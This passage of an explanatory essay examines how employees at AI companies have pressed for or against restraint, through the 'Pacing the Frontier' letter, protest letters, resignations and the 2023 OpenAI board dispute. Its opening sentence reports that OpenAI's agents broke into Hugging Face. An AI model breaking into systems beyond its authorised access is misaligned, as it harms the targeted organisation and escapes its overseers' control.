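Some researchers want restraint themselves and could help a government pursue it. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff at several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatures at launch (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). "Automated AI development" meant AI systems building better AI systems.

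The letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for a halt. Its signers included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it was not a revolt against management. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This support makes the letter weak evidence that employees can make a company act against its leaders' wishes. It is better evidence that many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown would cooperate and be less inclined to take the same work abroad.

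Employees have had less success when their companies disagreed with them. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed another letter in early 2026 urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon anyway, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over it. Google did give way in 2018, when staff objected to analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon. It let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work.

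Researchers who resign can inform the public, but they give something up to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Employees who stay can also help officials learn what a company knows, and California's AI law protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks.

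But a laboratory that loses its most worried employees may become less careful. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, left in 2024, complained that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. An earlier group that left OpenAI, partly over safety, had founded Anthropic. Their departure gave the United States one more frontier developer, which made an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

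Employees can also use the threat of leaving against restraint. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which answered to no shareholders, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. A sale of employee shares, worth millions to some of them, was also in doubt. Altman was back within five days. The directors had full legal authority over the company, but they couldn't run it without its staff. A national limit on training would be harder to defeat this way, because it would bind Microsoft too.
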